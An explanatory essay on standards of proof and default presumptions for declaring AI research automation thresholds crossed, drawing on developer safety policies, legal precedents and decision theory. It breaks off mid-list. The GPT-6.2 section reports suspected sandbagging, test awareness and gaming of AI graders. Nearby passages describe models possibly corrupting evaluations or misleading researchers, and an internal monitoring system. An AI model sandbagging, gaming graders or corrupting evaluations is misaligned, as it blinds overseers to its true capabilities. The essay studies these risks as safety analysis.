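# Standards of proof and default presumptions for declaring AI research automation thresholds crossed

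## What is being declared, who declares it, and what a standard of proof is

An AI research automation threshold is a level of AI contribution to AI research that a developer sets in advance. Crossing it triggers stated duties, such as tighter security or a published argument that the developer's systems are safe. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written such thresholds into their safety policies. The concern is that AI systems that speed up AI development could bring on other dangers faster than safeguards can keep up. The certifier is the person or body that judges when a threshold has been crossed. Today this is mostly the developer itself, though an outside evaluator or a public agency could do the job.

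It can be hard to judge whether a threshold has been crossed. In the autumn of 2026, after eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that its best guess was that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives METR's range for the true figure as 1.3 to 3 times, which extends well below and well above Anthropic's threshold of a doubling. More data might not have helped, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the confidential evidence as open to "multiple plausible interpretations" even among the researchers who saw it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on what it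 expected from future models. Another certifier with the same range could have said no. Which answer is right depends partly on how sure a certifier has to be, and on which answer is the default when nobody can be sure.

### The thresholds as written

Anthropic has reworded its threshold several times. In February 2026 the test was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take that to mean doubling either the pace at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic (2026) clarified in its policy change log that it meant the pace. Anthropic has since dropped the 2018–2024 baseline. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective July 8, 2026 sets out two ways to cross the threshold. The first is a set of models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and research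 engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration", for which Anthropic must "observe or expect" aggregate capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and also at double the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automating research or engineering, and not just adding staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continues.

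Doubling the rate squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a baseline year brings three times the compute and algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". At double the rate, one year brings two years' growth, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily produce that, because engineers who write code twice as fast may still wait in the same queue for training runs.

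The July revision also settled a case that had divided readers. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved a company's pace of progress, but AI tools restore the old pace. The AI-attributable speed-up, meaning the part of the pace caused by using AI, is then a factor of two, while the speed-up over the earlier period is a factor of only one. Anthropic would not count this as a crossing, because such a trend might continue without accelerating. It wants to catch the onset of recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, and it concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The threshold serves more as a warning than as a measure of present danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it an "early warning threshold" and finds no contradiction between Anthropic's July models plausibly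 having crossed it and their posing a low risk of catastrophe.

This wording implies several degrees of confidence. Anthropic may *expect* the doubling without having seen it, AI's part in it need only be *plausible*, and further acceleration has to seem *likely*. The wording gives no degree of confidence for the central fact, the doubling itself. A certifier who is 70 percent sure that the pace has doubled, and 70 percent sure that AI is behind any doubling, is only 49 percent sure of both together. If AI's part merely has to be plausible, the certifier can remain 70 percent sure that the threshold has been crossed. Two honest people could therefore share every estimate and still disagree about the crossing because they read "plausible" differently.

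OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) sets two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical when it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this by either a leading indicator, which is a research agent better than human scientists, or a lagging one, which is a full generation of model improvement in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A model at High requires security controls of a matching grade. At Critical, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards adequate for that level.

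Google DeepMind distinguishes acceleration from automation. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the acceleration level when people have used it to speed up AI development and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost. The framework recommends security level 3 for acceleration and security level 4 for automation, on a scale devised by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Security level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and rogue insiders, and security level 4 is meant to stop most operations by capable states. Google DeepMind also wants a safety case, a structured argument that a deployment is acceptably safe, before it releases a model past one of the framework's capability levels.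 For acceleration and automation, it wants one before large deployments inside the company too.

A certifier has to establish different sorts of fact for these thresholds. Google DeepMind's acceleration level concerns something that has already happened. Its automation level concerns what a model could do if it were used, as does OpenAI's superhuman research agent. Anthropic accepts a forecast. Evidence about the past tends to accumulate, but late, while a forecast is available in time but can't be checked until afterwards. How sure a certifier must be matters only when the range of plausible estimates includes the threshold. If the speed-up is somewhere between 1.3 and 3 times, it may or may not meet Anthropic's doubling threshold, but it falls short of OpenAI's fivefold indicator, leaving aside differences in baseline.

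### What follows, and who decides

When a threshold is crossed, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious security research projects, log all critical AI-development activity and use AI to search the logs for threats from insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". It also plans to run systematic alignment assessments, which test whether its models behave as intended, and to improve its internal search for jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) until it outperforms the outside participants in its bug-bounty programmes. It will report its progress in public risk reports. Security at roughly RAND level 4 is only among Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations alone.

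Anthropic commits to delaying development only if conditions beyond crossing the threshold are met. If it has or is about to have a model past the threshold, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It makes a similar commitment if it has "strong evidence" that every relevant competitor can already make such an argument. Both phrases set standards of proof that make delay less likely, because neither commitment binds Anthropic while it is unsure about its competitors. It may still choose to pause.

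Each of the three companies makes its own decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and a board committee has oversight. At Google DeepMind, internal governance councils decide. At Anthropic, staff experts draft the risk report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate. Anthropic needs approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can appoint directors, only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that its models add little to the risk that other companies already create.

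Outside reviewers may publish their disagreement with Anthropic but cannot overrule it. Anthropic must get a full external review of a heavily redacted risk report only once it has concluded that a model in the report crossed the threshold. Before that, review depends on Anthropic's own choice or on a request from the Trust. Outsiders are therefore guaranteed a look at the evidence only after the developer has made the finding they might have wanted to test. To its credit, Anthropic invited METR in before declaring anything, but it did not have to. Anthropic itself thinks that third parties, rather than developers, should eventually decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether the argument is good enough. It also thinks governments should harmonise their "standards of evidence" so that countries do not undercut one another.

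State laws have so far added disclosure requirements. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they define and assess the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires a similar framework and prompt reports of serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 also requires independent audits. Neither the Californian nor the New York law sets a standard of proof for finding that AI has automated AI research, or even names that as a threshold. The closest provision in SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.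 A developer could pass this test of honesty and care whether or not it concluded that the threshold had been crossed. If a developer's framework doesn't say how sure the developer must be, an auditor who checks compliance with the framework has no standard of proof to apply. Anthropic calls its scaling policy voluntary and handles statutory definitions in separate documents.

### Burdens, standards and presumptions

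Lawyers distinguish several parts of deciding under uncertainty that AI policies tend to conflate. The *standard of proof* is how confident the decision-maker must be before making a finding. The *burden of proof* determines which side loses if the evidence falls short of that standard, and it has two parts. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence to make the question worth considering. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if doubt remains once all the evidence is in. These two burdens can fall on different people. In most American states, a defendant who pleads self-defence must produce some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then disprove it.

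The distinction between the burden of persuasion and the burden of producing evidence matters here because the developer holds nearly all the evidence. Even METR could publish only part of what it saw, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If an outside body had to persuade the developer that a threshold had been crossed, and the developer didn't have to produce any evidence, in practice no crossing would ever be found. The burden of persuasion can also shift without an announcement. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for "an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far from Capability Thresholds", so doubt counted towards finding a crossing. Under the current text, the threshold is met if Anthropic determines that it is, so doubt leaves the threshold's status unchanged.

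A rebuttable presumption requires a decision-maker to accept a conclusion once certain basic facts are proved, unless the other side rebuts it. Courts presume that a properly addressed and posted letter arrived, and that a person missing without explanation for seven years is dead. In American federal civil cases, the usual presumption shifts only the burden of production, so the opponent must produce some contrary evidence but does not have to prove the conclusion false. Other presumptions also shift the burden of persuasion. For an AI research automation threshold, the basic facts might be a benchmark trend or the share of research work that AI performs, and the presumed conclusion would be that the threshold has been crossed.

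American law has a ladder of three main standards:

- *More likely than not* (a preponderance of the evidence) governs ordinary civil suits.
- *Clear and convincing evidence* applies where the stakes for one side are unusually high, such as committing someone to a psychiatric hospital against their will.
- *Beyond reasonable doubt* is the standard for criminal conviction.

Courts mostly refuse to put numbers on the two higher standards. In C. M. A. McCauliff's survey of federal judges, published in 1982, the average answers were roughly 55 percent for preponderance of the evidence, 75 percent for clear and convincing evidence and 90 percent for proof beyond a reasonable doubt, though individual answers varied a good deal. If a state sued a developer for breaking SB 53, the court would ordinarily decide whether a breach was more likely than not. That finding would not show how sure the developer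 should have been about its own models.

Rule-in evidence is strong enough to show that a threshold has been crossed, and rule-out evidence is strong enough to show that it has not. Evidence can be strong enough for one purpose and useless for the other. The odds of a crossing after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much likelier the evidence is if a crossing has happened than if it has not. A certifier who starts at even odds therefore needs evidence nine times likelier under a crossing to reach 90 percent, and evidence nineteen times likelier under no crossing to get down to 5 percent. Much evidence is too weak to rule a crossing in or out. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence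 interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval contains 2, so that indicator is not enough to rule a doubling in or out. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who agreed with many of METR's conclusions, in which he says that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much."

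Anthropic had faced the same problem in February 2026, when it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the threshold but acknowledged that "confidently ruling out" a crossing was getting harder. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. A developer can go further and make a precautionary designation, treating a model as past the threshold because the developer cannot rule out a crossing, without claiming that one has happened.

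### The break-even probability

One way to choose a standard, from decision theory, is to pick the one that minimizes the average harm from mistakes. John Kaplan, a law professor at Stanford, applied this idea to the decision whether to convict in his 1968 article "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process". It also applies directly to the decision whether to declare that an AI research automation threshold has been crossed.

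Let *p* be the certifier's probability that a crossing has happened. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, which is declaring a crossing that has not happened, and *M* the cost of a missed crossing, which is failing to declare one that has. A certifier who declares can only go wrong through a false alarm, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. A certifier who does not declare can only go wrong through a miss, at an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Declaring is cheaper when

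(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*, which rearranges to *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The fraction on the right is the break-even probability. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, which helps because nobody has good absolute figures for either.

| Relative cost of the two errors | Break-even probability | The same rule as a burden of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm 9 times as costly as a miss | 90% | Whoever claims a crossing must be 90% sure |
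| False alarm 3 times as costly | 75% | Whoever claims a crossing must be 75% sure |
| Equal costs | 50% | More likely than not |
| Miss 10 times as costly as a false alarm | 9% | Whoever denies a crossing must be 91% sure |
| Miss 19 times as costly | 5% | Whoever denies a crossing must be 95% sure |

Suppose a certifier puts the probability of a crossing at 40 percent. If a miss does 10 units of harm and a false alarm does 1, the expected harm is 0.6 from declaring and 4 from not declaring, so the certifier should declare even though a crossing is less likely than not. If a false alarm does 9 units of harm and a miss does 1, the expected harm is 5.4 from declaring and 0.4 from not declaring, so the certifier should not declare, even with the same evidence.

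A burden of persuasion and a standard of proof together set a single probability cutoff for declaring a crossing (see the last column of the table). A 90 percent standard puts the cutoff at 90 percent if the side claiming a crossing must meet it, and at 10 percent if the side denying one must. A rule that declares a crossing whenever the developer cannot exclude one with 95 percent confidence is the break-even rule with a 5 percent cutoff. Anyone who adopts it based on the relative harms of the two errors must hold that a miss is at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and should be willing to defend that figure.

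*F* and *M* each measure how much worse the wrong call is than the right one. *M* is therefore only the harm that a declaration would have prevented, which may be much less than all the harm that runaway AI progress could do. If a crossing triggers work that the developer has already begun, *F* and *M* are both smaller. Anthropic, for example, had launched its planned security research projects by April 2026, and its threshold calls for finishing projects of that kind, among other things.

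The formula also treats all speed-ups on the same side of the threshold alike. A speed-up of 1.95 is hardly safer than one of 2.05, though only the second crosses the threshold, and missing a crossing does less harm when the speed-up is just over the threshold than when it is far above. A careful certifier would average the harm from a wrong decision over the whole range of possible speed-ups. The certifier also has options besides yes and no. It could wait a month for the next model's scores, which would delay the response by a month if the crossing is real, or it could impose a lighter duty now and a heavier one later. Each option has its own break-even point. Anthropic leaves room for intermediate options when it writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding duties.

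## The case for declaring a crossing only on positive evidence

One approach puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a crossing has happened. A certifier then declares a crossing only when the evidence makes it at least more likely than not. Gaps in the data or a wide range of estimates don't change the model's status. Anyone who defends this cutoff by comparing the harms of the two errors must think that a false alarm is at least as harmful as a missed crossing.

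The main argument for requiring positive evidence is that a declaration burdens people who had no part in making it. If a public body found that a developer had crossed an AI research automation threshold, the developer would have to pay for tighter security and write a safety argument, and its customers might have to wait for a model. Others are affected even when a developer makes the finding about itself. OpenAI tightened its default limits on cybersecurity help when it released its GPT-6.2 models in November 2026, and according to the news site Infobae, it acknowledged that this restricts some legitimate research into software vulnerabilities. Those limits respond to OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold, but strict duties after a self-improvement finding could have similar side effects. People affected in these ways can reasonably ask for a reason they can examine. They can repeat a test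 or argue that it measures the wrong thing, but if the certifier declared a crossing because it could not exclude one, they have to prove a negative.

A low bar would also count nearly every capable model as having crossed. In October 2026, researchers published RSI Arena, a test in which ten frontier AI agents each received a base language model and a budget for experiments. All ten turned the base model into a working assistant, according to *2027*, a post by therandomarchivist on a personal blog. If doing one piece of AI research were enough for a crossing, all ten would have crossed. The strongest assistant came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which closed a median 76 percent of the gap to a reference model, yet OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra without rating it High for self-improvement. A security team that had to treat all ten agents as past the threshold could not use the threshold to decide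 which one to guard most closely.

False alarms also make later warnings less persuasive. If a well-calibrated certifier declares a crossing for ten models that each have a 10 percent chance of having crossed, about nine of the declarations will be false. Each one triggers the same security projects and public statement, and by the tenth it may be hard to persuade engineers or legislators to take it seriously. This worry is weaker for AI research than for storms, because everyone can see whether a storm came. Even after a long look inside Anthropic, METR was unsure whether the pace had doubled, so a false alarm about that threshold might never be discovered.

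### The Benzene case and the costs of precaution

American regulators faced a version of this dispute in 1978, when the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA had good evidence that high exposures cause leukaemia, but little direct evidence about exposures at or below 10 parts per million. It relied on its general policy for carcinogens, which was to assume that no level was safe where nobody had demonstrated a safe one, and to require the lowest level that industry could feasibly reach. OSHA estimated that the rule would require about $266 million of investment and reduce the exposure of about 35,000 workers.

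The Supreme Court rejected the rule in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for a plurality that OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure at 10 parts per million posed a significant risk to health. Industry did not have to show that 10 parts per million was safe. Stevens worried that the agency's assumption would let it impose enormous costs for little or no benefit.

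The burden was lighter than it sounds. Even a small risk could be significant. Stevens thought a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death significant, though not a one-in-a-billion chance. He also let OSHA use cautious assumptions when it interpreted the data, provided reputable scientists supported them. A certifier who borrowed this rule would have to show that a model had probably reached the threshold, but not that catastrophe would probably follow.

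Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting with three colleagues, objected that the plurality's approach prevented the agency from acting where science could not yet measure the risk. OSHA eventually met the burden, and in 1987 it again set the limit at 1 part per million, this time with a quantitative estimate of the danger. Someone who favours positive evidence can point out that the agency found its proof once a court insisted on it. But the new limit came nine years after the first rule, and in the meantime workers could lawfully be exposed to the higher level.

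In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a broader argument against acting without proof. A precautionary rule that requires regulators to prevent any possible harm, even an unproven one, rules out every option, including doing nothing, because every option might do harm. Keeping a new drug off the market protects patients from its side effects but denies them its benefits. Blocking nuclear power may mean burning more coal. Sunstein thinks such a rule seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers more readily than others. Declaring a crossing can also do harm, for example if new restrictions slow safety research that depends on the restricted model, or if customers move to a developer with weaker safeguards.

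This refutes the claim that declaring is always the safe choice, but it doesn't show that staying silent is safe, since a missed crossing could also cause harm. For catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities, Sunstein accepts a narrower principle that lets regulators pick the option with the least bad worst case. Much of the disagreement over AI thresholds is about whether runaway AI development is such a risk, so his argument can't settle the matter for either side.

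### What OpenAI relied on

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for two models released on November 17, contains a finding based on positive evidence. OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra, the larger model, meets its High level for AI self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol, a lighter model sold at a quarter of the price, does not. The two models have the same ratings for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry, so they differ only in self-improvement in OpenAI's safety assessment, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) noted.

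OpenAI has used more cautious language elsewhere. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), it said it was "treating" three earlier models as High for cybersecurity and biology, but stated flatly that none of them "reach" High for self-improvement. In August, it announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in a later model. In November, it wrote that Astra "meets" the level for self-improvement. It gave no probability for this finding, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI was 55 or 95 percent sure.

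Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI as thezvi, lists the five tests behind the finding:

| Test | Stage | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Initial | Work out from code and logs why an OpenAI research experiment failed |
| KernelGen 1P | Initial | Write a small program that runs a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than a reference version, with the same output |
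| NanoGPT | Secondary | Cut the time it takes to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Secondary | Improve a trained language model on a given task, within a fixed budget of time and computing power |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Secondary | Train a model on competition data and make predictions, which OpenAI ranks against reference solutions |

therandomarchivist reports that Astra's changes cut training time by an average of 42.87 percent (about 1.75 times as fast) and Sol's by 14.59 percent (about 1.17 times as fast) on a test that matches the description of NanoGPT. Any cut-off between 15 and 42 percent would have separated the two models, so the exact cut-off hardly matters on this test.

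Inferring from the tests that a model has crossed the threshold is harder. To judge whether a 42.87 percent cut is enough, a certifier would want to know what the mid-career research engineer in OpenAI's definition of High could achieve on the same task, and whether improvements found in short experiments with a small model on an Nvidia H100 chip carry over to the largest training runs. Suppose the certifier starts at even odds and thinks a result like Astra's is four times as likely from a model at High as from one below it. That result raises the probability that the model is at High to 80 percent. Five independent results of the same strength would bring the odds to more than a thousand to one. But these five tests are unlikely to be independent, because each sets a defined technical task, and a model that is good at such tasks but bad at the rest of an engineer's job could do well on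 all of them.

Mowshowitz similarly doesn't think the tests give a great picture on their own, though he considers them good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience of using the model internally. He credits the company with admitting the result instead of dodging it, but wishes it had shown more curiosity about scores that fell. He also notes that Astra and Sol are very close on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Someone could use that closeness to dispute the line between the two models. The experience of internal use would be harder to dispute, because only OpenAI has it. Outsiders also can't repeat the debugging test or the chip test without OpenAI's failed experiments and its chip. The finding therefore only partly meets the demand for reasons that others can contest.

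Models may also distort their own scores. Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and Mowshowitz suspects that it held back on some biology tests (sandbagging), which could hide a crossing. Mowshowitz adds in a later post, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, that the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which could fake a crossing. NanoGPT is harder to fake because the result depends on a clock and an accuracy target, but a model could still try less hard on it. Astra's high score is therefore stronger evidence that it has the ability than Sol's low score is that Sol lacks it.

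OpenAI's High level is also far from automation. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI (Owen, 2026), answers "No", based on early evidence. That is compatible with OpenAI's finding, because High describes a capable assistant and only the Critical level describes full automation. A certifier with a single threshold somewhere between the two levels would have had to choose between these pieces of evidence.

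OpenAI calls Astra the first model it has deployed *externally* that meets High. An internal model may have met it earlier, though the wording doesn't establish that one did. This possibility matters more for self-improvement than for most dangers, because a model can speed up AI research inside the company without ever reaching a customer. OpenAI was already using Astra internally before the release. Infobae reports that before expanding that use, OpenAI evaluated the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and built a system called Control Room that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. Whether the finding came in time depends on when a model at High first did research inside OpenAI, which was November 17 at the latest.

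The card includes a change log, and OpenAI corrected the card's wording on self-improvement on launch day. Mowshowitz paraphrases the change as "this is coming" to "this might someday happen", and calls the new version "close enough". Astra kept its rating, which the edit could hardly have affected because OpenAI's High threshold concerns what a model can do now. A company can cross Anthropic's threshold by *expecting* a doubling, so a similar change of wording could decide whether that threshold had been crossed.

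*Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, an article on the Polish technology site Geekweek, reports that another model met the High threshold for self-improvement within a week: the version of GPT-6.2 that OpenAI released for everyday ChatGPT conversations on November 23. If models' abilities keep rising, most new models may soon be declared over the threshold even under a standard that requires positive evidence. In that case, the objection that the bar is too low is about where the threshold lies, and a stricter standard of proof won't fix it.

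### An earlier finding of no crossing

Amazon took the same approach with a model that fell short of the threshold. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) applies a company framework with critical thresholds for automated AI research, for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model that crosses one needs extra safeguards or a pause in deployment. For AI research, the team assessed whether Nova Premier could, without human help, come up with strategies or ideas that might accelerate its own development, and concluded that it stayed within the threshold. METR reviewed the AI research evaluation, and the outside reviewers agreed that Amazon could release the model.

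If Nova Premier was as far from automating research as Amazon thought, any reasonable rule would have cleared it. The biology assessment was a closer call. Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, gave the model 120 prompts. It directly answered 78, including 44 that experts had marked as prompts it definitely should not answer. The firm concluded from this limited analysis that the model had a capability necessary but not sufficient to breach the threshold for biological threats. Amazon treated the model as not having crossed the threshold, which is consistent with a rule that requires positive evidence of a crossing. A rule that required Amazon to rule out a crossing might have given the opposite result.

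A further weakness is that a developer who tests a model with its safeguards on may find no positive evidence of an ability that the model has. In one hacking challenge, Nova Premier planned an attack, but a content filter stopped it before it finished, so its failure reflected Amazon's safeguards as well as the model's ability. The AI research evaluation also mixed ability with willingness, because it looked partly at whether the model would produce plans for self-improvement, especially harmful ones.

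### Proof that comes late or stays private

The most serious objection to waiting for positive evidence is that it may arrive after the effects the declaration was meant to prevent. METR could estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled only after the faster progress had happened. By then, AI use may have accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). OpenAI's lagging indicator for its Critical level has the same problem on a larger scale, since it requires a fivefold speed-up that lasts several months. Three months at that pace would produce fifteen months of progress at the 2024 rate before the proof was complete.

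Some of the damage might also affect the evidence. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card describes how a model could alter evaluation results, supply bad training data or mislead researchers about an experiment. Such contributions could "look like ordinary work" and still weaken the safety measures for later models. A certifier who waits for test results would then depend on research the model had helped to corrupt. There is no sign that this has happened with Astra, but it is one of the dangers OpenAI's self-improvement safeguards are meant to address.

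People who favour positive evidence can reply that tests of capability also count as proof. OpenAI reached its High finding through tests of what Astra can do, without waiting to see OpenAI's overall progress double. If waiting for test results is still too slow, people who favour positive evidence would lower the threshold and keep the standard of proof. METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Anthropic's measured speed-up runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times. A certifier who trusts that interval can't be sure of a doubling, but could already declare that a threshold of 1.5 has been crossed. Lowering the threshold seems right where there is a gradual measure such as speed-up. It works less well for a capability that appears suddenly, because there may be no earlier level to detect.

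Requiring positive evidence also depends on good tests, which are getting harder to design. Kumari, in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, reports OpenAI's warning that it is becoming harder to determine exactly how capable a model is, since a system may outperform people in some areas and be hard to evaluate in others. If tests become less informative as models improve, the same requirement for positive evidence gradually becomes harder to meet, even though nobody has decided to raise it.

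The other main objection is that if silence means no crossing, a developer can avoid the duties by running fewer tests or publishing fewer results. OpenAI rated Astra High, which shows that some developers will report a crossing anyway, though it is little evidence of what they would do if the duties were much more expensive. Developers can also have a reason to claim a crossing. Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold, and a company raising money may want to look as if its AI is building better AI. Requiring positive evidence also protects the public from that sort of exaggeration.

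The usual reply to the problem of silence is to require the developer to produce the evidence while leaving the burden of persuasion on whoever claims a crossing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants AI companies to be legally required to disclose their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and has begun publishing such data itself. Its research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. Experiments per researcher are at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, but computing power and the use of coding agents both grew over the same period. The agents rarely did high-level planning. Outsiders can tell from this that OpenAI uses AI heavily, but not how much faster its research goes as a result.

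Developers would therefore have to disclose the results of tests chosen because they could reveal a crossing, and someone outside the company would have to be able to request those tests. Kumari reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that today's voluntary policies may need to become mandatory standards, possibly involving third-party auditors, governments or international bodies. OSHA bore the burden of persuasion on benzene, but it could inspect workplaces and draw on outside scientists' studies of exposed workers. A certifier without similar access can't tell whether a developer reports nothing because it found nothing or because it didn't look.

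## The case for treating "cannot rule it out" as a crossing

The opposite approach puts the burden of persuasion on the developer. If the developer can't show that its models are safely below the threshold, the certifier treats the threshold as crossed. A company no longer gains by running few tests, because one that never looked for a crossing has no evidence to offer and comes under the stronger duties by default.

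People who favour this rule think a missed crossing does far more harm than a false alarm, mainly because a false alarm is easier to undo. If a developer tightens security around a model that turns out to be less capable than it feared, it can relax the controls later, having lost some money and time. But if it misses a crossing and someone steals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of a model that can do a research team's work, nobody can get the copy back. Waiting for proof is also riskier when progress is fast, because models improve more while the old safeguards are still in place. The argument fails if a false alarm does about as much harm as a missed crossing.

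An American appeals court accepted similar reasoning about leaded petrol in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had ordered refiners to cut lead in petrol in stages, under a law that let it control fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Ethyl, which made lead additives, argued that the agency needed proof of actual harm. Such proof was hard to get because people also absorbed lead from food, water and paint. The court upheld the order by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that where a law is precautionary and the evidence is at the frontier of science, the court would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect". He added that a small risk of a great harm can endanger the public just as a large risk of a small harm can. The break-even formula implies the same, since its cutoff falls as the harm from a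 miss grows.

The EPA's suspicion held up. A national health survey found that the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by about 37 percent between 1976 and 1980, closely tracking the fall in lead use in petrol. But *Ethyl* supports only part of the case for treating doubt as a crossing. Wright did not allow the agency to act on "hunches or wild guesses" and required it to point to evidence of a significant risk. A certifier who followed *Ethyl* would need some evidence that a crossing had happened, though less than proof. Under a "cannot rule it out" rule, the certifier could declare a crossing simply because the evidence against one was poor.

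### How sure is "ruled out"?

Nobody can be certain that a model lacks an ability, so "cannot rule it out," taken literally, would put every model past every threshold. The phrase needs a stated level of confidence to be useful, and each level implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Under the break-even formula, a 95 percent standard makes sense if a miss is at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and a 99 percent standard if it is at least 99 times as bad.

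Suppose two developers each put the probability of a crossing at 7 percent. If one requires 95 percent confidence to rule out a crossing and the other requires 90 percent, only the first has to declare one, though both can honestly say that they declare a crossing whenever they cannot rule it out.

The level also determines how good the tests must be, and they must get better as models improve. Suppose a certifier needs to get the probability of a crossing down to 5 percent. If the certifier starts at 10 percent, a test result about twice as likely without a crossing as with one is enough. The result must be 19 times as likely for a certifier who starts at even odds, and 76 times as likely for one who starts at 80 percent. A test that cleared last year's model may therefore be too weak to clear this year's, even if both models get the same score.

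Regulators can express the same idea as a safety margin. Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must include a safety margin when they judge whether a systemic risk, such as losing control of a model, is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that fail to draw out its full ability, the accuracy of similar past assessments and safeguards that people circumvent. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

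A confidence level can set the size of the margin below the threshold. Suppose a developer estimates its AI-attributable speed-up at 1.6, with a standard error (the typical size of a mistake in the estimate) of 0.25. If the errors follow a bell curve, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence is 1.6 + 1.645 × 0.25, or about 2.01, so the developer can't quite rule out a doubling. With a standard error of 0.1, the upper limit would be about 1.76, and the developer could rule one out. Better measurement shrinks the margin from 0.41 to 0.16, which gives developers a reason to measure well.

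A margin fixed in advance can be hard to check. Anthropic's first scaling policy, from 2023, included a sixfold "scaling buffer", but the company admitted in October 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

### Precautionary designations, 2025 to 2026

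Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained a version of the "cannot rule it out" rule. Anthropic would assess a model in depth if it was notably more capable than the last one assessed in this way, or if six months of better techniques for getting results out of models had accumulated. To keep its existing safeguards, it had to make an affirmative case that the model was sufficiently far below each threshold, which involved four steps:

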